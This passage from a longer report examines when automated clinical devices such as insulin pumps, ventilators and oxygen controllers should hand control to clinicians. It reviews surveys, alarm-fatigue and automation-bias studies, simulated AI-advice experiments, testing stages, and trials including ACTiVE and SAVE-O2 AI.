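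If the connection between a ventilator and the staff phones fails, the standard requires a fault alarm on the affected equipment. If the ward had turned off the bedside sound because the phones were carrying the alarms, the sound must come back on when the connection fails. Manufacturers must also disclose how long an alarm takes to pass through their equipment, and a hospital can use that figure directly in its time budget.

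### What 136 prescribers wanted

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians about AI that prescribes drugs without a clinician reviewing each decision. Three-quarters were physicians, and almost all the rest were nurse practitioners. They answered a short online survey about when the AI should stop and ask, who should set the threshold, and what the reviewing clinician should see.

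Few wanted such a system. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs, and reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

The survey described an escalation mechanism that halts the AI and sends the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold. Of those who answered, 67.4% said they would not permit AI prescribing without this mechanism. Some of them would probably refuse even with it, because the question had no option for refusing either way and this was the strictest answer available.

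Respondents also compared two AI prescribers that could escalate with one that could not, on a scale where 3 meant equally safe. They gave the "calibrated" prescriber an average of 3.71 and the "uncalibrated" one 2.06. That low rating is defensible, because a badly calibrated mechanism could falsely reassure staff and so be worse than none. However, the survey's definition explained escalation but not calibration, so some people may have read "uncalibrated" as "faulty".

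No single party received a majority of answers on who should set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies with several kinds of member together received 59.5%, and AI companies received 5.3%. For a bedside device, a regulator could reasonably approve a range and let each hospital choose within it, since the right threshold depends partly on how quickly local staff can respond.

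For someone designing a request, the most useful questions were about two cases the AI had escalated. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour any (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, the training data contained few patients like the one being treated (epistemic uncertainty). About 60% of respondents said the two cases needed fundamentally different approaches.

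| What the screen should show | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar patient |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The shift was large, and showing no recommendation was the most popular choice for the unfamiliar patient, but it fell short of a majority. More than a third still wanted the options. The argument for withholding them is that the confidence figures come from the same model that lacks experience with such patients, and a busy clinician might trust those figures anyway.

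Real cases often mix the two kinds of uncertainty, which LaRocco and colleagues themselves call a sensible objection. As a compromise, the system could show the data first and let the clinician open the options, which would carry a warning that they are based on data from few similar patients.

These are preferences, and nobody tested whether either screen led to better decisions. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and only about 3% worked in critical care. LaRocco and colleagues also did not test what happens when clinicians are short of time. A nurse at an infusion pump may have minutes to decide, whereas a prescriber can often leave a refill until the afternoon.

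"Patient data only" would also mean something different at the bedside, because treatment is already under way. A pump can leave out its recommendation for the next dose, but it must still show the current rate, the drug already given and what it will do if nobody answers.

### Acting first or asking first

The York project's insulin pump, described earlier, switches dosing scales on a 70% to 30% estimate and leaves an "uncertainty marker" for the clinician. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the new scale gives more or less insulin, which the example leaves out.

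Suppose that when a change is wrong, staff notice the marker and reverse the change in time in half of cases. The interruption from asking first counts as 2, and the clinician always gives the right answer. While the pump waits for that answer, it keeps the current scale, which has a 70% chance of being wrong. All values below are illustrative.

| Change | Harm if the change is wrong | Harm from waiting if the change is right | Act, then notify | Ask first |
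|---|---|---|---|---|
| More insulin | 100 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 | 0.7 × 2 + 2 = 3.4 |
| Less insulin | 5 | 20 | 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75 | 0.7 × 20 + 2 = 16 |

A system that is 70% confident in a change has reason to ask before an increase but to act at once on a decrease. Acting first on an increase would work as well as asking first only if staff caught about 89% of the wrong changes in time, which is a lot to expect when a marker on a screen is what alerts them.

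The 70% and the 30% also add up to 100%, which excludes the possibility that both scales are wrong. If the insulin is leaking into the bed, neither scale will work, and switching between them only delays finding the leak. The York guidance has a better example for that situation. When blood sugar doesn't respond to insulin and the pump predicts that it will lose control, it sounds an alarm, puts an alert in the electronic record and asks the nurse to take over.

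When acting first is justified, the notice should specify what changed and when, and provide an easy way to reverse it. If nobody has reviewed the change after, say, 30 minutes, the pump should replace the notice with a proper request.

### Taking over

At the bedside, a safe takeover could follow these steps:

1. The clinician takes control with one clear action. Until then, the device continues its fallback.
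2. Manual control starts from the rate the pump is delivering now, and not from zero or an old preset. If the device has paused the drug for safety, the drug stays paused until the clinician restarts it.
3. The screen shows that control is manual and keeps showing it.
4. The device displays the reason for the handover, the total drug given, the amount still acting and the recent trends.
5. The clinician checks the patient, the line and the sensor, and then sets the dose.

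The third step guards against what the FDA calls mode confusion. If a nurse thinks the pump is still adjusting the noradrenaline dose when it is only holding a fixed rate, nobody is controlling the patient's blood pressure.

In the York example, the nurse can also review the pump's projection of what will happen next. This could help, but the projection may be unreliable. The pump is handing over control because the patient has stopped responding as expected, and the projection may come from the same model that failed to predict the patient's response.

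### Restarting without an overdose

Before automatic control resumes, staff should confirm that the original problem has gone and recheck the entry criteria. They also have to enter what treatment they gave while the controller was off and when they gave it, as the FDA recommends.

An insulin dose shows why. Suppose a pump calculates correction doses with this formula:

dose = (blood sugar − target) ÷ fall per unit − insulin still to act

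The target is 8 mmol/L, and each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 2 mmol/L. As in the earlier example, a dose takes effect evenly over an hour, the pump allows at most 3 units that have not yet taken effect, and all values are illustrative.

The sensor fails, and the pump stops. More than an hour later, the patient's blood sugar is 16, so a nurse gives 4 units of insulin by hand, which should bring it down to 8. Fifteen minutes after that, a new sensor is working and the nurse restarts the pump. By then blood sugar is 14, and 1 unit has taken effect while 3 have yet to act.

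| | Nurse enters the 4 units | Nurse does not enter them |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin still to act, in the pump's record | 3 units | 0 units |
| Pump's calculation | (14 − 8) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0 | (14 − 8) ÷ 2 − 0 = 3 |
| Insulin actually still to act after the pump's dose | 3 units | 6 units |
| Expected blood sugar | 14 − 6 = 8 mmol/L | 14 − 12 = 2 mmol/L |

A blood sugar of 2 is dangerously low. The sensor was accurate, the formula was correct, and the pump stayed within its limit according to its own record. The limit failed because it relied on the same incomplete record as the dose calculation. When blood sugar starts to drop, the pump can stop giving insulin, but it can't remove the 3 extra units already given.

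The prompt should therefore ask a specific question. "How much insulin has the patient had since 13:10?" is harder to misread than "Enter any additional therapy", which is easy to skip. The pump should require a number, so that the clinician has to enter zero if no insulin was given. It should also list the doses already entered so that two nurses don't both record the same dose, which would leave the patient with too little insulin. The prompt should ask about other treatments given during the gap, such as intravenous glucose or a steroid.

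Sometimes nobody present knows what the patient received, perhaps because the nurse who gave it is on a break. The pump should then assume that a dose given by hand may still be acting and wait until it would have worn off, or ask a doctor to decide. Even with a complete answer, it makes sense to block correction doses for the first hour and raise the background rate slowly. That way, if someone has forgotten to report a dose, blood sugar will start to fall before the pump has added much more insulin.

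## Whether clinicians notice the request and respond well

The thresholds for interrupting a clinician were based on the assumption that the clinician called would prevent the harm 80% of the time. To do so, the clinician has to notice the request, reach the patient, understand the problem, choose the right response and carry it out. If these five stages were independent and equally reliable, each would have to succeed about 96% of the time. Success rates measured in hospitals and experiments are mostly lower than that, though by very different amounts.

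### Noticing a request among hundreds of alarms

Staff might miss a request because of alarm fatigue, a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) counted the alarms in a 27-bed Australian unit over 31 days. The patient monitors alone produced 600,452, and staff acted on 5% of them. The study also estimated ventilator alarms from the logs of seven machines. Together, the monitors and ventilators started a new alarm at each occupied bed every 69 seconds, or about 630 in a 12-hour shift. Staff would have to notice a pump's single request per shift among those alarms.

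Staff can also notice an alarm and reasonably do nothing. In *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit*, the median alarm lasted 8 seconds, which means many alarms stop before anyone could reach the bed.

*Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) counted any visible reaction to an alarm, even a glance at the screen, as a response. In the adult unit of an Israeli hospital, when nobody was already at the bed, staff responded to 64% of 117 monitor alarms but only 32% of 87 ventilator alarms. The low ventilator figure is worrying for an adaptive ventilator that relies on its own alarm to summon staff. The researchers then let nurses set the monitors' alarm limits, but the effect is unclear because the abstract gives the adult unit's response rate as 50% both before and after the change, while the detailed results show a fall from 64% to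 45%.

Staff can respond very quickly to a device that rarely sounds an alarm. In *Extension of Tablo TrEatmeNt Duration (XTEND) study*, a dialysis machine in intensive care gave a median of 0.4 significant alarms an hour, and staff resolved them in a median of 14 seconds. The machine's blood pump also stopped when these alarms occurred, which is hard to ignore, so the rarity of the alarms may not be the only reason staff responded quickly.

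### Getting to the bed

For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the private rooms of ten babies in a Dutch neonatal unit for about 2,400 hours. Every critical alarm went to a device the nurse carried. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms, after a median of 55 seconds. The odds of a response to a ventilator alarm were about a third of those for a low-oxygen alarm.

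Many of the nurses who stayed away probably chose sensibly. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, and nurses said they checked their handheld device and considered the baby's history before deciding whether to go. They also went more readily to unstable babies. But this triage could fail with closed-loop control, because a nurse who checks only the blood pressure on a phone would miss a rising noradrenaline dose.

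Nurses seem to reach the most serious alarms faster. HealthDay described a video study of 100 patients at a Philadelphia children's hospital, where half of all alarms went unanswered for 10.4 minutes or more. The researchers considered 50 of the 11,745 alarms critical, and nurses responded to those in about a minute on average. In the earlier time-budget example, the nurse also took a minute to arrive, and help still came 30 seconds too late.

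*Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses in Istanbul took a mean of 13 seconds to respond to high-priority alarms. For medium-priority alarms, the mean was 36 seconds in one unit and 57 seconds across three others. The nurses knew that researchers were observing them, which may have made them quicker.

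Average response times don't show the slow responses that matter most for a fallback mode. Diekmann, Fernandes and Oliveira (2026), in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, timed 49 alarms during 84 hours of observation in São Paulo. The mean response took 2.5 minutes, but three alarms went unanswered for more than five minutes. A nurse answered one of these, a ventilator pressure alarm, after 14 minutes and then had to call a physiotherapist to deal with the problem. Five of the 49 alarms needed a second person.

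### Understanding the problem

A clinician who arrives quickly may still not know what the alarm means. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, intensive-care nurses described their training as too theoretical. One said, "No training has ever told me what the ventilator alarm sounds like."

Measurements of understanding are much weaker than measurements of speed. Topçu and colleagues report that correct identification of high-priority alarms was only 16% before training and 18% afterwards. These figures may be too low. Both match fractions of 61, almost the whole group of 62 nurses, yet high-priority alarms were rare, so the calculation may have counted nurses who never encountered one as failing to identify it.

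A controller's request for help is harder to understand than an ordinary alarm because the nurse has not been making the dose changes and has to work out from the screen what happened over the last few hours.

### The AI Clinician simulation

The best-known experiment on the next stage, deciding, grew out of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system from Imperial College London. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. According to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*, the team used safety rules from intensive-care experts to compare the system's suggestions with doctors' decisions. The team then retrained the system with penalties for breaking the rules, which made it safer in the situations the rules covered.

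Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would catch unsafe suggestions. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each saw six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The researchers wrote the advice themselves instead of taking it from the AI Clinician, so that they could control which recommendations were unsafe. They told the doctors this only afterwards.

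For each patient, the doctor first chose a fluid rate and a noradrenaline dose for the next hour. The screen then showed the AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could change the doses or ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. The first recommendation was always safe, and two of the other five were unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

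| Doctors' response | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The paper's headline figure, that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, includes cases where a doctor would not have stopped the recommendation but asked for another opinion. Including these cases assumes that a senior colleague would have stopped it. Even then, about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead. Doctors would also have stopped about 44 safe recommendations, which could cause harm if the patient needed the treatment.

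In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the "nurse" tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%), which is a useful safeguard only if a senior colleague is available.

The experiment can't show whether explanations improved decisions, because every doctor saw all four. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked. Doctors looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, and almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice,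 but 19 doctors were too few to confirm the difference. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings did not match how much they had looked at them. They also did not look back at the chart or monitor more often to find out what was wrong with unsafe advice.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Half of them saw explanations with the AI's ratings, but these did not protect them from a biased model.

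The 83% figure is probably too high for a busy ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no other patients, and they knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively. They were also reviewing advice rather than supervising a machine that was already acting. Someone asked them directly whether to stop each dose, but a pump that gives a wrong dose with high confidence would not prompt anyone to check it. The result therefore applies best to a device that asks for approval before changing a dose.

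### Harder cases and subtler errors

A later experiment by a different team used cases with less obvious right answers. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical-care physicians up to six written cases, with AI advice for all but one. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. This time, the advice came from a real model trained on patient records. On past records, the model's recommendations had a higher estimated value overall than clinicians' decisions, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case.

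| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if the physician had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made far better decisions than if they had always followed it. They often changed poor advice to a neighbouring dose instead of accepting or rejecting it. But they chose the exact treatment recommended in 27% of cases, compared with 8% when they had not seen the recommendation, and poor advice did not clearly influence them less than good advice. None of the three advice formats led to significantly better decisions than no advice.

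Most of the prescribers in LaRocco and colleagues' study wanted to see a similar list of options when several drugs were defensible. Here, the list made almost no difference, and one physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

The unaided physicians made the optimal choice less than half the time. A suboptimal choice isn't necessarily harmful, so this figure doesn't measure how often clinicians would prevent harm when a machine asks for help. But a machine that defers its most difficult decisions will often pass them to people who also find them difficult.

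### When wrong advice persuades people

Automation bias has two forms. Clinicians may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments test only whether they follow wrong advice, usually about a diagnosis.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted correct recommendations more than incorrect ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI and mostly kept to their own judgement.

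Whether AI advice makes clinicians more accurate depends heavily on how often the AI is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements, and 96% of those switches ended in a correct diagnosis. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, they were right only 32% of the time, so resisting it more would have made them less accurate. Overall, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

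*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, summarises an experiment with a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

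Differences in study design may explain why these results seem to conflict. The sepsis doctors in the simulation, the radiographers and the ear clinicians all gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and wrong advice did relatively little damage. The mammogram experiment deliberately built up trust in the AI first, as months of using a reliable device would. The tasks differ too much to prove that answering first protects people, but it is easy to try. If there is time, a pump that needs a decision about a dose could show the doctor the patient's data and ask for a choice before displaying its own proposal.

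Automation bias also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that the doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments.

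### Losing skill and awareness

Each of these experiments presented separate cases, so none could measure loss of skill, which would develop over months of not doing a task. The mammogram results suggest that such a loss would matter, because less experienced readers were much more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is only indirect evidence, since years of experience are not the same as recent practice.

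It is reasonable to worry that clinicians will respond poorly when an automated infusion system asks for help, because automation leaves them with only the hardest cases. A hospital could schedule periods of manual control and record how well staff manage, though it would lose some of the benefit of automation.

Awareness can suffer sooner. The eye-tracking results suggest that even an alert doctor may focus on a strange recommendation and not look back at the patient's data. Advice can also have the opposite effect. One physician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study spent longer thinking about the patient because it felt as if someone were watching. But that physician had a case to solve and a question to answer, unlike someone supervising a pump that has worked well all night.

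### One doctor who keeps switching the machine off

In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, Tom Lawton, an intensive-care consultant in Bradford, describes how every few weeks he tries an automated system for weaning patients off a ventilator. "The longest I've ever left the system running is four hours," he says. Sooner or later it does something that makes no sense to him and that it can't explain, so he turns it off.

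This account shows that an experienced doctor may abandon a system whose actions he can't interpret, and that an attentive supervisor does intervene. It can't show that the machine was wrong, because the article doesn't name the system or report what happened to the patients. Some of the actions that puzzled Lawton may have been harmless or even better than his own choice, since doctors in the simulation would have stopped 29% of safe recommendations. In Arnal and colleagues' study of INTELLiVENT-ASV, by contrast, staff were willing to leave the ventilator in automatic control almost all the time.

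Lawton preferred an experimental tool that predicts whether a patient will be ready for weaning in the next hour and shows which measurements influenced the prediction. The hour's notice improves safety by giving a doctor time to check. The explanation, however, may mainly make people more willing to use the tool. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), explanations generally made 24 intensive-care clinicians more confident in an AI's sepsis advice. That added confidence is useful when the advice is good, but it doesn't help clinicians catch errors.

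### From decision to action

The simulation ended when the doctor said "stop". At a real bedside, the doctor still has to find the right control, change the treatment and deal with the cause. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* judged responses to intensive-care alarms by whether nurses checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Before training, 61% of responses were ineffective, and afterwards 53% were. Ineffective responses included silencing the alarm, answering late and switching it off without looking for the cause.

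Some of those alarms may have needed no action, so the figures don't show how often patients went without help. They are still a reason not to treat a silenced alarm as a solved problem. The device should check whether the treatment has changed or the patient has improved, and alert clinicians again if neither has happened.

### What chance of rescue can a designer assume?

A clinician in the loop makes a system safer in some conditions but does not guarantee safety. People are good at catching extreme errors when they are already at the bedside, have time to think and must answer a direct question. They do worse when the error is plausible, the machine has usually been right, or nobody asks them anything.

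The chance of rescue depends on whether a clinician arrives in time as well as on what they decide. In the Dutch neonatal unit, a nurse was already in the room for a median of 34% of alarms and arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the rest, or about 51% in total. If those nurses then made the right decision as often as the doctors in the simulation, the chance of rescue would be 0.51 × 0.83, or about 42%, before allowing for mistakes in carrying out the decision. This figure combines different staff, patients and tasks, and most of the neonatal alarms were brief, so it isn't an estimate for any real ward. But it is about half the 80% assumed in the cost rule, and using it would raise the basic threshold from 2.5% to 4.8%.

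An average can also hide the nights when patients are most at risk. Suppose each of the five stages succeeds 98% of the time on a quiet night and 80% on a busy one. The chance of rescue is then 90% on the quiet night and 33% on the busy one. If half the nights are busy, the average is 62%, well above the chance on a busy night. Planning should therefore be based on busy nights, as with arrival times.

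A hospital that measures a 33% chance that a clinician will notice a request and respond well should bring staff closer, reduce other alarms or narrow what the machine may do alone, rather than just let the decision rule reduce the number of calls.

| Situation | Assumption until the hospital has its own measurements |
|---|---|
| A clinician at the bedside reviews an obviously extreme dose, with time to think | About 80% |
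| A clinician at the bedside reviews a plausible but wrong dose | Well below 80%; test it with realistic errors |
| The device calls someone from elsewhere | The share of calls answered within the time budget on a busy shift, multiplied by the chance of a correct response |
| The device is wrong and does not ask | Zero until the next scheduled examination |

These values are judgements based on limited evidence. Because some requests will go unanswered, a designer should also repeat the calculation with the chance of rescue set to zero for every request, to check whether the dose limits and fallback mode alone would keep the patient alive. If they would not, someone has to stay at the bedside.

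## Testing the system before and after it reaches patients

Most of the numbers in a design, including the detector's sensitivity and the chance that staff respond in time, are assumptions until testing replaces them with measurements. It makes sense to begin testing where a mistake can't hurt anyone and then add real equipment, staff and patients one step at a time.

| Stage | What is real | Failure of asking it can reveal | What it can't show |
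|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | The control software | The machine doesn't ask about unusual patients, or asks constantly | Problems nobody programmed |
| Real hardware, simulated patients | Software, pump and electronics | Delays in the equipment make the request late | How staff respond |
| Deliberate faults | Software, pump and electronics | A fault triggers no request, or a misleading one | Faults nobody thought of |
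| Usability tests | Device and staff | Staff miss the request, misunderstand it or do the wrong thing | Habits that form over months |
| Silent running | Patients and live data | Missed cases and false requests in ordinary care | Effects of the machine's own treatment |
| Supervised use | Patients and the machine's treatment | Problems that the machine causes and doesn't report | How it performs when nobody is watching |
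| Randomised trial | Treatment in participating hospitals | Harm or benefit from the whole arrangement | Rare failures |

### From simulated patients to real staff

The FDA calls testing entirely virtual when the sensor, controller, pump and patient are all software. Engineers can run thousands of cases this way, including ones too dangerous to try on real people. For noradrenaline, they might vary each simulated patient's sensitivity to the drug, start a hidden bleed at a random time, and count how many patients reach a dangerous blood pressure before the machine asks for help.

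The simulated patient should run on different equations from the controller. Otherwise, every prediction fits, and the controller is never tested on a patient who responds unexpectedly. The FDA notes that the model used for testing is generally different from the one used for design and may be more detailed. It also recommends checking the model against clinical data that were not used to build it.

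The next stage connects the real device to a simulated patient. Instruments measure how much drug the pump actually delivers and pass the amount to the computer model. The model calculates the new blood pressure, and a signal generator sends it to the device as if it came from a patient. This can expose delays that a purely virtual test leaves out. A request that takes 15 seconds in simulation might take 40 on the real device, which would make a 75-second time limit unworkable. The test rig can also add delays, so the FDA recommends measuring them and allowing for them in the analysis.

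Engineers can then deliberately introduce faults and other disturbances. The FDA's list includes noisy or missing sensor signals, a failed pump, extreme delivery rates and a change in the patient's other treatment. Testing these one at a time isn't enough, because faults and emergencies can happen at the same time. *Pulse oximetry signal loss during hypoxic episodes in preterm infants* cites earlier research in which oximeters lost their signal more often when oxygen saturation was low. Unplugging the sensor only while a simulated baby is stable would miss this dangerous combination, so the test should also remove the signal while saturation is falling.

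Usability tests examine how staff use the system. If the instructions rely on a user to recognise an unsafe condition and step in, the FDA wants results showing that this is adequate protection. Participants should get the same training as ordinary users, because a nurse who has just been trained individually by the manufacturer will probably do better than one on a night shift. The machine should work well for an hour or two before anything goes wrong, so that participants have time to become complacent. Unlike the AI Clinician simulation, the test should also include some wrong doses without asking participants about them.

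Even a good simulation may not reproduce the mistakes people make with automation. The FDA therefore says some devices may need usability testing during real clinical use.

### Silent running and supervised use

In silent running, the stage IntelliLung has reached, the software receives live data but staff never see its output. Reviewers can compare when the system would have asked for help with when the patient needed it, which gives a first estimate of missed cases and false requests in ordinary care.

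The estimate applies to patients whom clinicians are treating. Suppose the silent machine would have doubled the noradrenaline at 2 pm, but the nurse left it alone. By 3 pm the patient's condition differs from what it would have been under the machine's treatment, so the machine's later requests may not be the ones it would make when in control. Silent running also can't measure how clinicians would respond to the requests, because nobody answers them.

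Supervised use fills part of this gap. *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* describes a prototype for ventilated patients that sounded a signal and displayed a proposed oxygen setting every 30 seconds. The prototype kept the last setting when the oximeter's signal was too poor. At one proposal every 30 seconds, a supervisor would have 120 to check each hour, which is feasible for a short study but not for a ward.

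Learned policies are also starting to reach this stage in anaesthesia. Veeva's *AI assisted blood pressure control during anesthesia* lists a randomised trial at two centres in which reinforcement learning guides anaesthetists' dosing. The main outcome is time at the right depth of anaesthesia, and the others include drug consumption, low blood pressure and time in recovery. The listed objectives don't include how often anaesthetists reject the advice, or why. Recording this would take little effort and would show where the policy should have asked for help.

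### ACTiVE: the largest trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV

The ACTiVE trial compared the automatic mode INTELLiVENT-ASV with conventional ventilation in seven intensive-care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland. According to *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), the team randomised 1,514 adults within an hour of starting ventilation and analysed 1,201 of them, 602 on the automatic mode and 599 on conventional ventilation. It excluded the other 313 because it didn't obtain their written consent, which it sought after treatment had begun. About a fifth of each group was excluded, so the exclusions probably didn't favour either side.

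The main outcome was ventilator-free days, meaning how many of the first 28 days a patient spent alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died counted as zero. The figures below come from the trial's abstract and The Bottom Line.

| Outcome | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Duration of ventilation in survivors | 3.3 days | 2.6 days |
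| Severe hypoxaemia (very low blood oxygen) | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mostly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The odds ratio for ventilator-free days was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.06. The median was slightly higher with the automatic mode, but the odds ratio below 1 appears slightly unfavorable to that mode, as do the figures for deaths and duration. These differences could easily be due to chance. The team had planned the trial to detect a difference of 1.5 days.

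The results for hypoxaemia and rescue treatment look better for the machine. Each was statistically significant on its own, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Someone who tests 20 outcomes at the usual 5% level should expect about one to look significant by chance. These results are good reasons for another trial, but they don't yet show a benefit.

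Breath quality was also better with the automatic mode. The odds of a breath being in a more favourable zone were 1.5 times as high (1.43 to 1.57), and 26.9% of breaths fell in the critical zone, compared with 45.0% under conventional ventilation. But only 13% of patients, about 156 people, had enough data for this analysis. Botta and colleagues had planned to restrict it to centres that could collect data from the ventilator's communication port, so these patients may not represent the rest, and the narrow interval doesn't account for that possibility.

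The exclusions limit what the trial can show about asking for help. Besides people with unreliable oximetry, the team excluded those with a body mass index above 40, stiff or partly removed lungs, or nerve and muscle diseases that prolong ventilation. A standard algorithm might well need a clinician's help with these patients. About half of the participants were on a ventilator because of a cardiac arrest or a neurological problem, and some of them may have had fairly healthy lungs that were easy for the controller to manage.

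The centres were also unusually capable. Some probably already used INTELLiVENT-ASV, and their clinicians were interested enough in ventilation to run a trial of it. Staff treating the conventional group followed a lung-protective protocol and checked at least three times a day whether patients could do more of their own breathing. This left the machine little room to improve on conventional care. The Bottom Line suggests that automation might do better in hospitals with fewer staff and less expertise. That is plausible, but those hospitals might also be slower to answer the machine's requests for help.

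Staff could change the ventilator's settings at any time. The median patient in the automatic group spent 96% of ventilated hours in the assigned mode. For someone ventilated for 3.3 days, the remaining 4% is about three hours. The protocol required staff to record why they changed modes, but it counted a deviation only if the patient spent more than half the time in the wrong mode. Neither the abstract nor The Bottom Line's summary gives the reasons for these changes, or how many requests for help or missed cases there were.

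The Bottom Line concludes that the trial establishes the safety of automated modes. That seems fair for the average patient in a well-staffed unit, although the interval for deaths runs from a 14% lower risk to a 25% higher one. The published results don't describe how well the machine detects when it needs help, so the conclusion is too strong on that point.

### Trials of automated oxygen

Very premature babies need extra oxygen, but too much can damage their eyes and lungs. In *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,082 infants born before 28 weeks to automatic or manual oxygen control, in 32 units across four countries. Death or one of three serious complications occurred in 39% of the automatic group and 41% of the manual group (adjusted odds ratio 0.90, 97.5% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.24). The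 trial stopped early because recruitment was poor.

Staff closely supervised the machines in *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen*. The protocol encouraged them to adjust the oxygen by hand whenever the automatic setting seemed wrong. If the controller made oxygen levels swing up and down, they had to change its settings or interrupt it. The abstract doesn't report how often they did either. It reports four serious incidents involving the software, none with apparent harm, and recommends testing each algorithm before routine use.

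The units used three types of ventilator, which may have performed differently. In LMU's *Automated ventilation systems in neonatology* (2026), Andreas Flemmer, one of the doctors involved, says that the type used on his wards cut dangerous lung complications by 35%. The trial found no overall effect, so a favourable result for one of the three devices could be luck. Either way, a trial of "automatic oxygen" doesn't establish that any particular algorithm works.

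SAVE-O2 AI tested automatic oxygen delivery in 300 adults who were breathing on their own at four US hospitals. Critical Care Reviews reports that patients on automatic oxygen had an oxygen saturation of 90 to 96% for 85% of the time, compared with 63% under manual control. Most of the improvement came from avoiding too much oxygen. The trial showed no clear effect on respiratory failure, deaths or time in hospital.

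Every patient wore two oximeters. The benefit was 28 percentage points when measured by the sensor that controlled the machine, but only 14 when measured by the hospital's separate sensor. A controller can correct only the errors that its own sensor detects, so that sensor's readings will tend to overstate how well the controller works. Trials of other closed-loop devices should also use an independent measurement where possible.

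In one SAVE-O2 AI incident, the machine clearly should have asked for help. It responded to a poor oximeter signal by raising a sleeping patient's oxygen to its maximum of 15 litres a minute, and the patient then had a nosebleed. The team began requiring humidified oxygen above 8 litres a minute, which protects the nose but doesn't fix the controller's response to a bad signal. Because the machine's alarm sounded only in the patient's room, a second oximeter stayed connected to the hospital's central monitoring.

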